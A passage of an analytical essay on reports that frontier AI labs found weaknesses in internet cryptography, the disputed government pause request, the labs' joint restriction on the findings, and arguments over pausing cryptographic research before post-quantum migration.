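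Later findings were more sensitive. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the results. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was disputing reports that it had requested a pause.

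In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat. The companies did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

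The statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten existing systems, but opposes slowing the research that leads to them. She argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on her business.

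The companies' separate discoveries support her argument. If Anthropic had stopped looking, OpenAI would still have found weaknesses, and other developers may find them later. A pause by one company would have gained little time, and a pause by all American companies would not have stopped researchers elsewhere. The risk of theft is a reason to stop looking, because nobody can steal a result that does not exist. But better security can also reduce that risk without leaving defenders ignorant of the weaknesses.

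Goldwasser's argument is stronger for finding a weakness than for turning a known one into a working attack. Once the companies had warned the government, defenders had a good reason to change their encryption. Further work on the same weakness might show how urgent the change was, but it would also create something much more valuable to steal. A pause on building complete attacks could therefore be reasonable even if a pause on all cryptographic research would not be.

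There may be little time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If open-weight models trailed in this work by as long as they do in hacking, counting from December, they would catch up between April and July. The two companies might finish just in time, but many organizations with older systems probably would not.

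The joint restriction shows that close competitors can adopt similar limits without either gaining an obvious advantage. But this was an easy case, because few customers pay for help with breaking widely used encryption and both companies rely on that encryption themselves. Their cooperation is weak evidence that they would both give up an ability that earned them a lot of money.
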